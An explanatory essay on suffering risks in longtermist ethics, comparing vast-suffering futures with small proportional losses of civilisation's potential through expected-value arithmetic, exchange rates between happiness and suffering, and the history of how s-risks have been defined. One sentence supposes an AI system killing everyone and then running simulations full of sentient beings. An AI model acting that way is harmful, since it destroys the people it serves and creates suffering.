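# Suffering risks and small losses of civilisation's potential: the expected-value arguments

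## What outcomes are being compared, and how?

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Discussion of them developed within longtermism, the view that improving the far future deserves very high priority. This discussion draws on decision theory and on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how to value futures with different people in them.

Longtermists usually begin with the number of beings who might exist in the future. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that if humans or their descendants settle space, or create digital minds that can feel, future beings might far outnumber the people and animals now on Earth. Many of those lives might be very good, but past growth has had mixed effects. Industrialisation made people richer, but it also brought factory farming, which by 2020 was killing about 70 billion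 land animals a year.

A civilisation on a cosmic scale could therefore fall slightly short of its potential, say by settling one star system fewer than it might have, or it could contain more misery than Earth has ever seen. People who want to help the far future have limited money and time, so they need to judge which of these possibilities matters more. That depends partly on how likely each one is and partly on how much happiness counts relative to suffering.

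### Expected value

Nobody knows which future will come about, so any comparison has to account for uncertainty. The standard tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can pay for one of two projects. The first is certain to cure 3 people of a disease. The second has a 10 per cent chance of curing 50 people, and otherwise cures nobody. If every cure is worth the same, the first project has an expected value of 3 cures and the second has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 cures. Someone who goes by expected value picks the second, even though it will probably cure nobody.

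Expected value multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability, so an outcome ten times as large and a tenth as likely counts the same. An action's value is the difference it makes to expected value. If an extra grant raised the second project's chance of success from 10 to 11 per cent, the grant would be worth half a cure, whether or not the project succeeded. Philosophers disagree about whether to follow expected value when probabilities are tiny or outcomes are terrible, but nearly all the arguments about s-risks start from it.

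### Potential, and losing some of it

The comparison also needs a measure of how much a future could be worth. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the forum post *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, understands humanity's potential as the set of all possible futures that remain open to us. Potential can also mean the most value that Earth-originating civilisation could realise over its whole future, which is a single quantity and so makes sizes easier to compare. A proportional loss is a loss stated as a share of that quantity.

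If a civilisation could fill 10^20 star systems and fills all but one, its proportional loss is only one part in 10^20. In absolute terms, however, the loss might exceed everything good that has happened so far, since all of human history has taken place within a single star system. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category?* argues more generally that a difference between two outcomes can be negligible compared with the distance from either of them to utopia without being negligible in itself. The commenter compares this to calling one person's terrible experience "negligible" next to all the bad things in the world over ten years, which need not be callous.

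The best-known concept in the field, existential risk, depends partly on the proportion of potential lost. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A loss of potential must therefore be both permanent and drastic to count. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, would be horrible, but Bostrom classes such events as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. Losing one star system in 10^20 could well be permanent, but it would not be drastic. A fall from 10^20 star systems to 10^9 would meet both conditions. A billion star systems is still an immense civilisation by our standards, but it is only one part in 100 billion of what was possible. Bostrom calls one way of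 ending up there a "whimper", in which the things we value survive only to a minuscule degree of what civilisation could have achieved.

Ord deliberately leaves vague how drastic a loss of potential must be to count as an existential catastrophe, though he requires that the greater part of our potential be gone and very little remain. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an earlier post by the same writer as the Venn diagrams, proposes the wording "the vast majority" of potential, and then discusses how to treat real losses that fall short of that. A civilisation that lost a third of its potential would not have suffered an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, but its loss would be far greater than the loss of one star system.

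In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys possible definitions of such a catastrophe and asks, among other things, whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. An event might make every good future much less likely without ruling any out, which would greatly reduce expected value but leave potential unchanged. Comparing a small, certain loss with an uncertain disaster requires both notions, since potential gives a scale for the size of an outcome and expected value accounts for its probability.

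Bostrom writes in *Existential Risk* that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will fill 10^20 star systems with good lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10^14 star systems in expectation, so a single star system matters very little by comparison.

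### Five outcomes

Five imagined futures are enough to set out the problem.

- **Full utopia.** Civilisation spans 10^20 star systems, everyone has an excellent life, and nobody suffers.
- **Utopia less one star system.** Everything is the same, except that one system stays empty.
- **Utopia with headaches.** All 10^20 systems are full of excellent lives, but each year one person in 100 billion gets a headache.
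- **Extinction.** Intelligent life from Earth dies out early, and nobody exists afterwards to be happy or to suffer.
- **A vast-suffering future.** Civilisation is as large as in the full utopia, and everyone endures torture all the time.

These examples are deliberately extreme, and nobody offers them as forecasts. The headaches show how suffering can be vast in total but tiny in proportion to the population. If each star system held ten billion people, there would be 10^30 people altogether and 10^19 headaches a year. That is more than a billion headaches a year for every person alive today, yet each inhabitant would get one only every 100 billion years on average. Because the total amount of pain is enormous by present standards, this utopia would be an s-risk on some definitions but not on others.

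Extinction on the list is also stipulated to be an empty future, which leaves out two complications that the Venn diagrams post mentions. Some ways of dying out might leave suffering behind, for instance if an AI system killed everyone and then ran huge numbers of detailed simulations containing sentient beings. There may also be suffering creatures elsewhere in the universe whom humans could one day have helped.

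A vast-suffering future is also an existential catastrophe. Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but loses its potential. A civilisation of universal torture would be a very clear case of failed continuation. The relevant comparison is therefore between a vast-suffering future and a *small* loss of potential, not between s-risks and existential risks, since those categories overlap.

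### Three ways of valuing them

Let H be the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering. A classical utilitarian values the outcome at H − S, so a unit of happiness cancels a unit of suffering. Many people think this gives suffering too little weight. They can instead value the outcome at H − kS, where the exchange rate k is the number of units of happiness needed to offset one unit of suffering. Classical utilitarianism is the case where k equals 1. The suffering-only view gives happiness no weight and values the outcome at −S.

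The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on s-risks, gives the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two are equally intense, there are three units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone whose k is below 3 would judge this outcome good, someone whose k is exactly 3 would judge it neutral, and someone whose k is higher would judge it bad, or appalling if they count only suffering.

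The exchange rate means little until someone fixes the units, which is hard to do. DiGiovanni describes two approaches. One is to compare people's verdicts on particular trades. If Anna would accept one extra case of kidney stones in the world in exchange for a thousand more experiences of falling in love, and Ben would not, Ben's ethics are more focused on suffering. This gives only a relative ranking. The other approach is to choose a unit that does not already contain a moral judgement, such as the intensity of an experience or the energy the brain uses in having it, and then ask how many units of happiness should make up for one of suffering. Only the second approach yields a number for k, and that number depends on the unit chosen.

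With that caution, the three views value the five outcomes roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Classical utilitarianism | Exchange rate k (above 1) | Suffering-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full utopia | Positive, as large as possible | Positive, as large as possible | Zero |
| Utopia less one star system | Positive, almost as large | Positive, almost as large | Zero |
| Utopia with headaches | Positive, almost as large | Positive, almost as large unless k is enormous | Negative, tiny beside the vast-suffering future |
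| Extinction | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Vast-suffering future | Negative, enormous | Negative, k times the classical figure | Negative, enormous |

The last column shows the view of someone who counts only suffering. On this view, the full utopia, the utopia with one empty system and an empty universe are equally good, and all three are slightly better than the utopia with headaches. If potential is the most value a civilisation could realise, then on this view it is zero. Extinction achieves that at once, so no potential is lost.

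What counts as a loss of potential depends on one's moral theory, so people with different theories can use the phrase to mean different things. In a passage on voluntary extinction, Bostrom grants that if it were better not to exist, humanity's dying out should not count as an existential disaster. He says that his definition of sudden extinction assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. The Venn diagrams post says that on a sufficiently suffering-focused theory, anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might count as an existential catastrophe.

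Some related views do not fit neatly into the table. "Negative utilitarianism" is a common name for the suffering-only view, but DiGiovanni uses it for views that give suffering, or intense suffering, lexical priority, meaning that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh it. Happiness may still count on these views, but only between options that tie on suffering. Other philosophers accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts it can still care a good deal about making existing people happier for its own sake, which the suffering-only view rules out.

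### "Fanatical", and the two claims

The word "fanatical" has three meanings in this debate. *Fanatical weighting* means giving one moral concern all the weight, so that other concerns can only break ties. The *fanaticism problem* arises when a person is unsure which moral theory is right, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous determines their choice, however little credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) they give it. *Probability fanaticism* is the thesis that any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently greater one.

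A person can be fanatical in one of these senses and not in another. For example, someone might care only about suffering and still refuse to act on tiny probabilities. DiGiovanni mentions several philosophers who think it irrational to prefer reducing the chance of a dreadful outcome by an arbitrarily small amount to preventing a milder and much more likely one.

Two claims about small losses and vast suffering come from an exchange of comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as they can. In both claims, "fanatical" refers to fanatical weighting.

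The first claim is that even people who count only suffering should almost completely ignore small amounts of suffering in comparison with a vast-suffering future, provided they give both possibilities non-negligible credence. Faced with a risk of the headaches and a risk of the torture, they should put practically all their effort into preventing the torture. On their view the headaches are still bad, and are the only thing wrong with that utopia, but effort spent on preventing them would do far more good elsewhere. The claim holds only if the factor by which the torture is worse is much larger than any factor by which the headaches are more probable.

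This claim compares two amounts of suffering within a single moral view, so it doesn't require a decision about what happiness is worth. One participant in the exchange at first read it as weighing suffering against lost happiness, and objected that it assumed a common scale for comparing different moral theories, but later withdrew that reading.

According to the second claim, people who care about civilisation's potential but also give some weight to other moral concerns should accept very small proportional losses of that potential for the sake of those concerns, even when the losses are huge in absolute terms. For example, under this claim a civilisation should leave one star system in 10^20 unsettled if doing so would let it keep a solemn promise or spare some group of beings severe pain.

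A classical utilitarian who gives no weight to other moral theories will settle the star system whenever the happiness it could hold exceeds the happiness that the promise or the relief would bring, and a star system can hold a great deal. Admitting a second concern is not enough to change this. If a person converts every concern into units of happiness and adds up the totals, the star system may still outweigh the alternatives by a wide margin, because its absolute size has not changed. The second claim therefore needs a way of balancing moral concerns in which the share of the potential at stake matters as well as the amount.

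## When does suffering count as astronomical?

A utopia with headaches can count as an s-risk under one definition of "astronomical" suffering but not under another. S-risk researchers at first compared future suffering with all the suffering on Earth so far. Some time between December 2019 and 2022, they began comparing it with the suffering they expect in the future.

### More suffering than Earth has seen

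Althaus and Gloor set out the older definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credit Brian Tomasik, who wrote about astronomical future suffering in 2013, with essentially coining the term. They originally defined an s-risk as an event that would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The threshold is an absolute amount, so it doesn't depend on how large the future civilisation is or how happy most of its members are.

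Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. They class this event as an s-risk. It creates more than a million billion unhappy beings for every person alive today, yet only one being in 10^10 is unhappy. At that rate, today's population of about eight billion would include, on average, less than one unhappy person.

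Suppose that each happy being has one unit of happiness and each unhappy being one unit of suffering. A classical utilitarian then values this future at 10^35 − 10^25, which is within one part in 10^10 of its value without the event. Someone who gives suffering k times the weight of happiness still thinks the future good on the whole unless k reaches 10^10. Althaus and Gloor accept that the event is not an existential risk, except perhaps in the "rather weak" sense that civilisation would realise a little more of its potential if the 10^25 were happy too. For the classical utilitarian, that improvement would increase the future's value by two parts in 10^10.

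Max Daniel added a condition about severity in a talk that became the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). Following Bostrom, he classified risks by scope (how many individuals they would affect) and severity (how bad the outcome would be for each one). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people, and lifelong torture is arguably even worse for the victim. Daniel placed s-risks at the far end of both scales, describing them as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. He defined them as risks of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale" and kept the comparison with past suffering on Earth.

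If headaches are not severe, Daniel's definition leaves out the utopia with headaches. Where mild suffering ends and severe suffering begins is a question of value, and versions of the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Risks of astronomical suffering* differ in their wording. In one version, filling the universe with "mildly unhappy experiences" would probably be an s-risk, though not a fate worse than death. Another version has "experiences of severe suffering" instead of "mildly unhappy experiences". But requiring suffering to be severe does not set a minimum proportion of beings who suffer. If the 10^25 unhappy beings are in agony, their future meets Daniel's definition too, even though they are only one in 10^10.

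Daniel also presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, which is hard to reconcile with the 2016 example. The Center on Long-Term Risk allows for exceptions in a passage it revised in June 2019. It says that a universe with one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness could be an s-risk without being an existential risk, if humanity's full potential could include that much suffering. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering may well believe that it could. Anyone who accepts that exception should also accept one for the 2016 example, where the proportion of suffering is 2.5 billion times smaller. The *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* post accordingly calls it a mistake to treat s-risks as a subset of existential risks.

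### Absolute amounts and proportions

One participant in the forum exchange about small losses and vast suffering traced the confusion to a mismatch between the two definitions. Bostrom counts only drastic losses of potential as existential catastrophes, so any existential catastrophe is a huge event for the civilisation that suffers it. The older definition of s-risks has no such requirement, so it covers a galaxy of occasional headaches as well as one of constant torture.

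The participant asked what would happen if people defined losses of potential in the same way as s-risks. Any risk of losing much more welfare than has ever existed on Earth would then count, including the risk of starting space settlement a few minutes late and so settling one star system fewer. The participant called these "nano-x-risks" and thought they would deserve almost none of the attention that existential risks do.

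By the same reasoning, the 10^25 unhappy beings do not belong in the same category as 10^35. The participant complained that discussions of s-risks often conflate hellish futures with futures that most people would call utopian. A better term would let people say that a future containing an s-risk is bad, or at least that an s-risk would matter greatly in the history of suffering if it happened.

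Another participant thought the criticism was fair but replied that "existential risk" is just as frustrating a term for people with other values. On suffering-focused views, and on many others that do not treat happiness and suffering symmetrically, there is a massive moral difference between human extinction and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Althaus and Gloor had made a similar objection to Bostrom's definition in 2016, calling it unfortunate that one term covered both extinction and events that lead to vast suffering.

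Whether extinction and a future of vast suffering belong in the same category depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. If the full utopia is worth 1, extinction 0 and the vast-suffering future −k, then extinction loses 1 compared with the utopia and the vast-suffering future loses 1 + k. For a classical utilitarian, k is 1, so the losses are 1 and 2, which are close enough to share a category. If k is 1,000, the losses are 1 and 1,001.

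Both terms are too broad, but the problem with the older definition of s-risks arises on more moral views. Extinction and dystopia differ in value only for people who give suffering extra weight. The headaches and the torture differ by many orders of magnitude on every view in the table of five outcomes, even the view that only suffering matters.

Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, criticises another absolute definition, which Tobias Baumann uses in *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). Baumann defines s-risks as risks that the future will contain astronomical amounts of total suffering on an unprecedented scale. Rozas finds it hard to say where such amounts begin. Hurting a finger tomorrow morning is clearly not an s-risk, and suffering that spreads throughout the galaxy clearly is, but many cases fall in between. Baumann's definition does not count the rise of industrial animal farming as an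 s-risk that came true, and Rozas thinks this is too restrictive. He would rather include any possible future that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering".

Rozas also objects to adding up suffering without regard to anything else. He imagines a civilisation spread across the universe in which everyone has an amazing life, apart from a very mild unpleasant sensation that lasts a few minutes. With enough people, the total suffering is astronomical, and on Baumann's definition this future is a very serious s-risk. This objection is in tension with the complaint about animal farming, which calls for a lower threshold. Replacing "astronomical" with "substantial" would lower the threshold, but it would also let in more of the trivial pains that Rozas wants to keep out.

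Rozas suggests looking instead at average well-being or counting the lives in which the bad outweighs the good. He warns that all the options have unpalatable implications, though he doubts that those of the total view are the least bad. Both alternatives avoid the problem of the mild sensation, since the average stays high and nobody has a bad life. They give different results for the 10^25 unhappy beings, who would barely change the average but would all be counted if their lives are bad on the whole. Averaging also has a problem with scale, because one tortured person alone in the universe gives the same average as 10^35 people enduring the same torture.

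### Suffering relative to what people expect

The 10^25 example also drew an objection outside philosophy. In November 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent body of the Center on Long-Term Risk, opened a fund for work on s-risks and described its mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. In the comments on the foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, a reader quoted the example and said that such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome", not something to prevent. The reader worried that the fund might consider human extinction less bad than such a future.

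One of the fund's managers replied that he personally held that view, that a colleague disagreed, and that it would not affect the fund's decisions. The managers wanted to avoid actions that were slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. He promised to stop equating s-risks with worst cases, and said that his colleagues were already thinking of changing the definition. He wrote that it might make more sense for the term to cover only the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected future suffering.

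Another commenter still thought that 10^25 unhappy individuals sounded like an s-risk, since a universe can be good on the whole and contain something terrible. The manager agreed that the suffering was worth preventing, but said that almost every value system favours curing the unhappy minority's problem and leaving the rest of the future alone, while very few favour preventing the whole future, including its happiness.

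The Effective Altruism Foundation thread later records a different definition from the manager's proposal. It defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significant means "significant relative to expected future suffering". Expected future suffering includes only suffering that people's actions can affect. Suppose that 10^45 beings are suffering in parts of the universe that nobody from Earth can ever reach. If their suffering counted, the torture of all 10^35 beings in our own future would be only one part in 10^10 of the total, and no preventable event would count as an s-risk.

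The dates on the older pages are misleading about when the definition changed. The 2016 article and the 2017 talk both now carry the new wording, and the article says it was last edited in August 2019. But *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a 2020 post, reports that the Center on Long-Term Risk was still repeating the old definition in December 2019, with a warning that it might soon change. The commenter who announced the new definition wrote "We at CLR", a name the institute took only in March 2020 according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*, which suggests that the announcement came then or later. The new wording was added to the Venn diagrams post in 2022, after Gloor pointed it out.

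In his comment on that post, Gloor gave two reasons for the change. Calling a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches an s-risk could unintentionally suggest that somebody ought to prevent the entire utopia. It could also make s-risks in general look unimportant, because such headaches would not be a practical priority even for longtermists who focus strongly on suffering.

How well the new definition works depends on what someone believes about the future. For example, a person might give 50 per cent credence to the future with 10^25 unhappy beings, a smaller credence p to a future in which all 10^35 beings suffer, and the rest to there being no suffering. If we measure suffering by the number of beings who suffer, all equally badly, their expected future suffering is p × 10^35 + 0.5 × 10^25.

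| Credence that all 10^35 suffer (p) | Expected future suffering | The 10^25 case divided by expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^33 | 10^-8 |
| 1 in a million | 10^29 | 10^-4 |
| 1 in 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^25 | About 0.67 |
| Zero | 5 × 10^24 | 2 |

With no credence in universal suffering, the 10^25 case is twice expected suffering and plainly an s-risk, but with a credence of 1 per cent it is a hundred-millionth of expected suffering and no longer counts as one. Two people can therefore agree about every moral question, and about exactly what an event would do, and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. Either of them could also change her mind after learning something about a separate danger.

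A commenter in the Effective Altruism Foundation thread noticed this dependence and also found the wording ambiguous. It might mean that the event, if it occurred, would raise expected suffering well above its present level. A catastrophe with a probability of 99.9999999 per cent would then not qualify, because expected suffering already includes nearly all of its harm, and its occurrence would add only about a billionth of that harm. The commenter suggested comparing the futures with and without the event. The difference is then the whole harm of the catastrophe, which is about equal to expected suffering, so the catastrophe counts. The table uses this second reading.

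The term's dependence on credences is not a problem for people choosing which dangers to work on, since they must consider probabilities anyway. But the new definition is less satisfactory as a description of outcomes. In the last row of the table, the future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones is an s-risk again, though the fund's reader would still call it amazing. The new definition excludes such futures only for people who give enough credence to much worse ones.

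The new definition does not guarantee that s-risks are priorities either. Suppose the credence in universal suffering is one in 10^30. That future would still be an s-risk, because its 10^35 sufferers far exceed the expected total of about 5 × 10^24, but it would contribute only 10^5 sufferers to that total. The fund manager's proposal would exclude this future because it judges scenarios by their contribution to the total. Gloor acknowledges that s-risks under the new definition could still be negligible for many longtermists if very bad futures are unlikely enough, or if nobody finds a promising way to prevent them.

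Definitions of existential catastrophe raise a similar problem. Greaves asks what kind of probabilities a definition based on expected value should use. One way to avoid the question is to measure suffering against the most that a civilisation could contain, which would parallel Bostrom's use of potential. DiGiovanni comes close to this when he writes of suffering that is significant "relative to the scale of the long-term future as a whole". If that scale is 10^35 beings, the 10^25 case is one part in 10^10 and never an s-risk, whatever anyone believes. But this rules it out even for someone who is sure that nothing worse could happen.

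## If only suffering counts, do small differences matter?

The claim is that even people who count only suffering should almost completely ignore headaches when comparing them with torture. It is easiest to check on one precise version of the suffering-only view. Suppose Clara adds up all the suffering in a possible future, no matter who feels it or when, and always chooses the action that minimises expected suffering. In an account of suffering-focused ethics, Knutsson and Vinding describe minimising total suffering as probably the most popular form of strong negative utilitarianism. They also mention related views that, unlike Clara's, count other bad things, such as injustice, or give happiness some role.

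### Lost happiness and added suffering

Most people would call a future slightly worse if it had a little less happiness or a little more suffering. Clara gives no weight to the missing happiness but full weight to the extra suffering.

Someone who thinks only suffering counts would see no loss if half of the full utopia's star systems stayed empty. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any form of utilitarianism. He thinks it unreasonable to call a lifeless planet a disaster, and sees nothing bad in nobody creating happy lives there.

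The verdict holds only for what Knutsson calls a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. Entertainment can relieve boredom and convenience can relieve frustration, so a civilisation without them might suffer more. If leaving a star system empty disappoints people who had hoped to live there, Clara counts their disappointment.

In the utopia with headaches, Clara may even welcome the loss of a star system, because an average system of ten billion people has one headache every ten years and an empty one has none. The same reasoning applies to every other system, so she would prefer all 10^20 to be empty. This is close to the standard objection to her view, that negative utilitarians would have to favour destroying the world. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, identifies that objection as the most common argument against negative utilitarianism.

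If the headache rate doubled, however, the utopia would contain twice as much suffering, and Clara would have twice as much reason to do something about it. Reducing the risk of torture may be a better use of her limited time and money, but that doesn't make any headache less bad.

### How much worse is the torture?

To compare the headaches with a vast-suffering future, Clara needs to know how long each kind of pain lasts and how bad an hour of it is. Suppose a headache lasts four hours, the torture never stops, and an hour of torture is 1,000 times as bad as an hour of headache. She can then express both in headache-hours per person per year.

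- **Headaches.** One person in 100 billion has four hours of pain a year, which averages 4 × 10^-11 headache-hours per person.
- **Torture.** Everyone has 8,760 hours of pain a year, and each hour counts as 1,000 headache-hours, which makes 8.76 × 10^6 per person.

The second figure is about 2.2 × 10^17 times the first. Both futures have the same number of people, so population size cancels out.

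With a ratio this large, the torture can account for most of the suffering Clara expects even if it is very unlikely. Suppose she is certain that the headaches will happen unless the torture does. The torture then accounts for most of her expected suffering if its probability exceeds 1 in 2.2 × 10^17, which is slightly more than the chance that a fair coin will land heads 58 times in a row. If she thinks the torture has a one in a million chance, the headaches make up only about one part in 200 billion of her expected suffering.

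The figure of 1,000 and some of the others are guesses. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Its last column gives the probability above which the torture makes up more than half of expected suffering.

| Assumption changed | Torture divided by headaches | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^17 | 4.6 × 10^-18 |
| A headache lasts 24 hours | 3.7 × 10^16 | 2.7 × 10^-17 |
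| An hour of torture is only 10 times as bad | 2.2 × 10^15 | 4.6 × 10^-16 |
| An hour of torture is a million times as bad | 2.2 × 10^20 | 4.6 × 10^-21 |
| Only one person in a million endures the torture | 2.2 × 10^11 | 4.6 × 10^-12 |
| Everyone gets one headache a year | 2.2 × 10^6 | 4.6 × 10^-7 |

The relative badness of torture matters less than one might expect. If an hour of torture were no worse than an hour of headache, the ratio would still be about 2 × 10^14, because the headaches are so rare. Even if Clara assumes that headaches last a day, that torture is only 10 times as bad, and that only one person in a million endures it, the ratio is still about 370 million.

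The assumption that both futures are equally large is much more important. Suppose the torture happened in just one star system. Its ten billion victims would endure about 9 × 10^16 headache-hours a year. The headaches across all 10^20 systems of the utopia come to 4 × 10^19, over 400 times as much. If Clara could prevent only one of these, then by her arithmetic, she should prevent the headaches. Many people would disagree, because they doubt that any number of mild pains can outweigh torture. But for someone who simply adds up suffering, the headaches are a huge amount of it, and they seem negligible only when compared with a future that is hellish nearly everywhere.

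Duration affects the ratio in the same way. If the torture lasted one year and the utopia a billion, the ratio would fall by a factor of a billion, to about 200 million.

### From totals to choices

Even Clara should not divide her money in proportion to expected suffering. She should spend each dollar where it prevents the most suffering, and a dollar cannot always reduce a large problem. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, a 2021 essay on future suffering, explains that this means, in principle, working out how much suffering an action would prevent in each possible future and weighting each amount by that future's probability. The essay concedes that this is often infeasible, which is why people use rules of thumb such as "focus on the worst cases".

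In Clara's two-future example, let *h* be the total suffering that the headaches would cause. The torture would then cause about 2.2 × 10^17 *h*. The value of an effort that lowers the probability of torture is the reduction in probability multiplied by that amount.

Suppose Clara has to choose between two projects that cost the same. One would certainly abolish every headache in the utopia, which saves *h*. The other would lower the probability of torture by 10^-12, or one in a trillion, and leave the headaches alone. It saves 10^-12 × 2.2 × 10^17 *h*, or about 220,000 *h*. The project that will almost certainly make no difference is worth roughly 200,000 times as much as the one that is sure to work. The order reverses only when the change in probability falls below about 5 × 10^-18. (Strictly, if the probability moves from torture to the headache utopia, Clara should subtract the headaches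 that people there will have, but this makes no visible difference to the result.)

In this calculation, cutting the probability of the torture by 10^-12 is worth the same whether that probability starts at one half or one in a million, although some philosophers think that people should discount very small probabilities. The starting probability does limit how large the cut can be. If it were only 10^-20, preventing the torture altogether would be worth about 0.002 *h*, and preventing the headaches would take priority.

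Many people will find abolishing the headaches more satisfying, since it would leave a perfect world, while the other project would leave the danger almost unchanged. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, warns about this kind of effect, called proportion dominance. People tend to feel that helping 10 victims out of 10 is more important than helping 10 out of 100. Cutting suffering from 10 units to none can therefore seem more worthwhile than cutting it from 100 units to 90, though the reduction is the same.

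Baumann uses a less extreme comparison to explain why someone might concentrate on the worst futures. He imagines one future with no severe suffering, a second with about as much as there is now, and a third with suffering on an astronomical scale. The second still has factory farms or something like them, and wild animals suffer much as they do today. Someone who concentrates on the worst cases believes that the difference in badness between the second and third futures is far larger than the difference between the first and second. Preventing the third then comes first, even after allowing for its lower probability. Someone who rejects this might try to make a future free of suffering more likely.

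DiGiovanni also thinks that preventing the worst outcomes looks more promising than trying to turn typical futures into ones with no suffering, since some futures could plausibly be far worse than typical. But both writers are comparing efforts as well as futures, and we can't tell how easy a disaster is to prevent from its size.

### What if the worst futures are hard to prevent?

Suppose the torture has a probability of 1 per cent and Clara can do nothing to change that. It accounts for practically all the suffering she expects, but she has no reason to spend anything on it. If she can cure even one headache, she should do that instead. Baumann allows in a note that reducing s-risks might be far less tractable than reducing suffering on smaller scales. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* adds that some futures may contain so much suffering precisely because suffering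 is hard to prevent in them.

The suspicion is reasonable, because in a civilisation where everyone endures torture, whoever has power is presumably unwilling or unable to stop it. In the utopia, someone with a headache can probably get help. But Clara might be able to make the hellish future less likely to begin, rather than relieve pain inside it. Reducing that likelihood could be easy or hard, no matter what life there would be like.

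The difficulty would also have to be very great to change her decision. If the torture project in the earlier example were 1,000 times less effective than she thought, it would lower the probability by 10^-15 and still be worth about 220 times as much as abolishing the headaches. Abolishing the headaches would be worth more only if the project were more than 220,000 times less effective than she thought.

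The comparison also favoured the headache project by assuming that it would certainly abolish every headache in a civilisation of 10^20 star systems. Nobody today could be sure of that. Baumann lists several obstacles to influencing the distant future, including that later generations may undo what people do now and that a vast number of other decisions may dilute its effect. These obstacles also affect a project to prevent distant torture. If the headache project could remove only one headache in a million, the torture project would match it by lowering the probability of torture by about 5 × 10^-24. A difference in tractability therefore favours the headache project only if the obstacles are much worse for the torture project.

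There is also less need for Clara to work on the headaches. Baumann notes that future people may be better placed than we are to solve many problems. If they can keep 10^30 people happy, they will probably notice the headaches and treat them, so money that Clara spends on headaches now may only duplicate later efforts. The same can apply to s-risks, because future people may work on those too. DiGiovanni describes s-risks as very neglected at present, which would make a little extra effort especially valuable, but Baumann warns that a judgement about neglect should include future efforts.

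A more serious difficulty is that an attempt to prevent the torture might make it more likely. If Clara thinks her project is just as likely to raise the probability as to lower it by the same amount, its expected effect is zero, however much is at stake. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommends avoiding premature action, since making an s-risk more likely could be the worst thing a person ever does. He thinks people can still find strategies that help in many different scenarios, as they do in business and politics without being able to predict the outcome.

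Projects to cure headaches could also make things worse. A cure that abolished every headache but raised the probability of torture by 10^-12 would add about 220,000 times as much expected suffering as it removed, so Clara should reject it. Emptying the utopia would prevent the same amount of suffering as the cure, *h*, so she should also reject any plan to do that if it made the torture even slightly more likely. Someone with Clara's values might have a different and much stronger reason to want an empty universe, which is that it would rule out the torture, but the headaches would add almost nothing to that reason.

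### Diminishing returns

Even if Clara should spend her first dollars on preventing torture, she need not spend them all that way. People usually take the best opportunities first, so later dollars do less good than earlier ones. At some point, another dollar spent on preventing torture may do less good than a dollar spent on preventing headaches.

When that happens depends on how quickly the returns fall. Suppose the first million dollars spent on preventing the torture lowers its probability by 10^-12, and a million spent on the headaches would abolish them all. If the second million spent on preventing the torture does half as much as the first, the third does a third as much, and so on, then the hundredth is still worth about 2,200 times as much as the headache cure. Clara should keep funding prevention of the torture until she has spent about 220 billion dollars on it.

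Returns could also fall much faster. If each million dollars does half as much good as the one before it, the eighteenth is worth about 1.7 times as much as the headache cure, and the nineteenth about 0.8 times. Clara should then spend 18 million dollars on reducing the torture before turning to the headaches. The ratio between the two kinds of suffering is the same as before, but a moderately rich foundation could now reach the point where it should spend money on headaches.

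A ratio of 2.2 × 10^17 means that the larger problem takes priority until the best remaining opportunity to reduce it is extremely poor. The ratio does not by itself justify spending nothing on the smaller problem. How soon that point arrives depends on what can be done about the torture and on what others have already done. A small donor may never reach it with her own money, but if others have spent enough on preventing torture, even her first dollar might do more good elsewhere.

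### Improvements that cost nothing

Some improvements don't take resources away from the larger problem. If someone in the utopia has a headache and Clara has a spare painkiller in her pocket, she should hand it over. Doing so reduces suffering, and a worse danger is no reason to leave the headache untreated. Likewise, a city planner choosing between two equally cheap ventilation systems should pick the one that causes fewer headaches.

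Giving something a small weight has different consequences from giving it none. If Clara can add a star system full of happy people without giving anything up or affecting suffering, she has no reason to do it or to refrain. If she can prevent a single headache without giving anything up, she has a reason to, and on her view she would be wrong not to. She wouldn't divert money from preventing torture on any ordinary scale for either, but only preventing the headache could decide between options that are otherwise equal.

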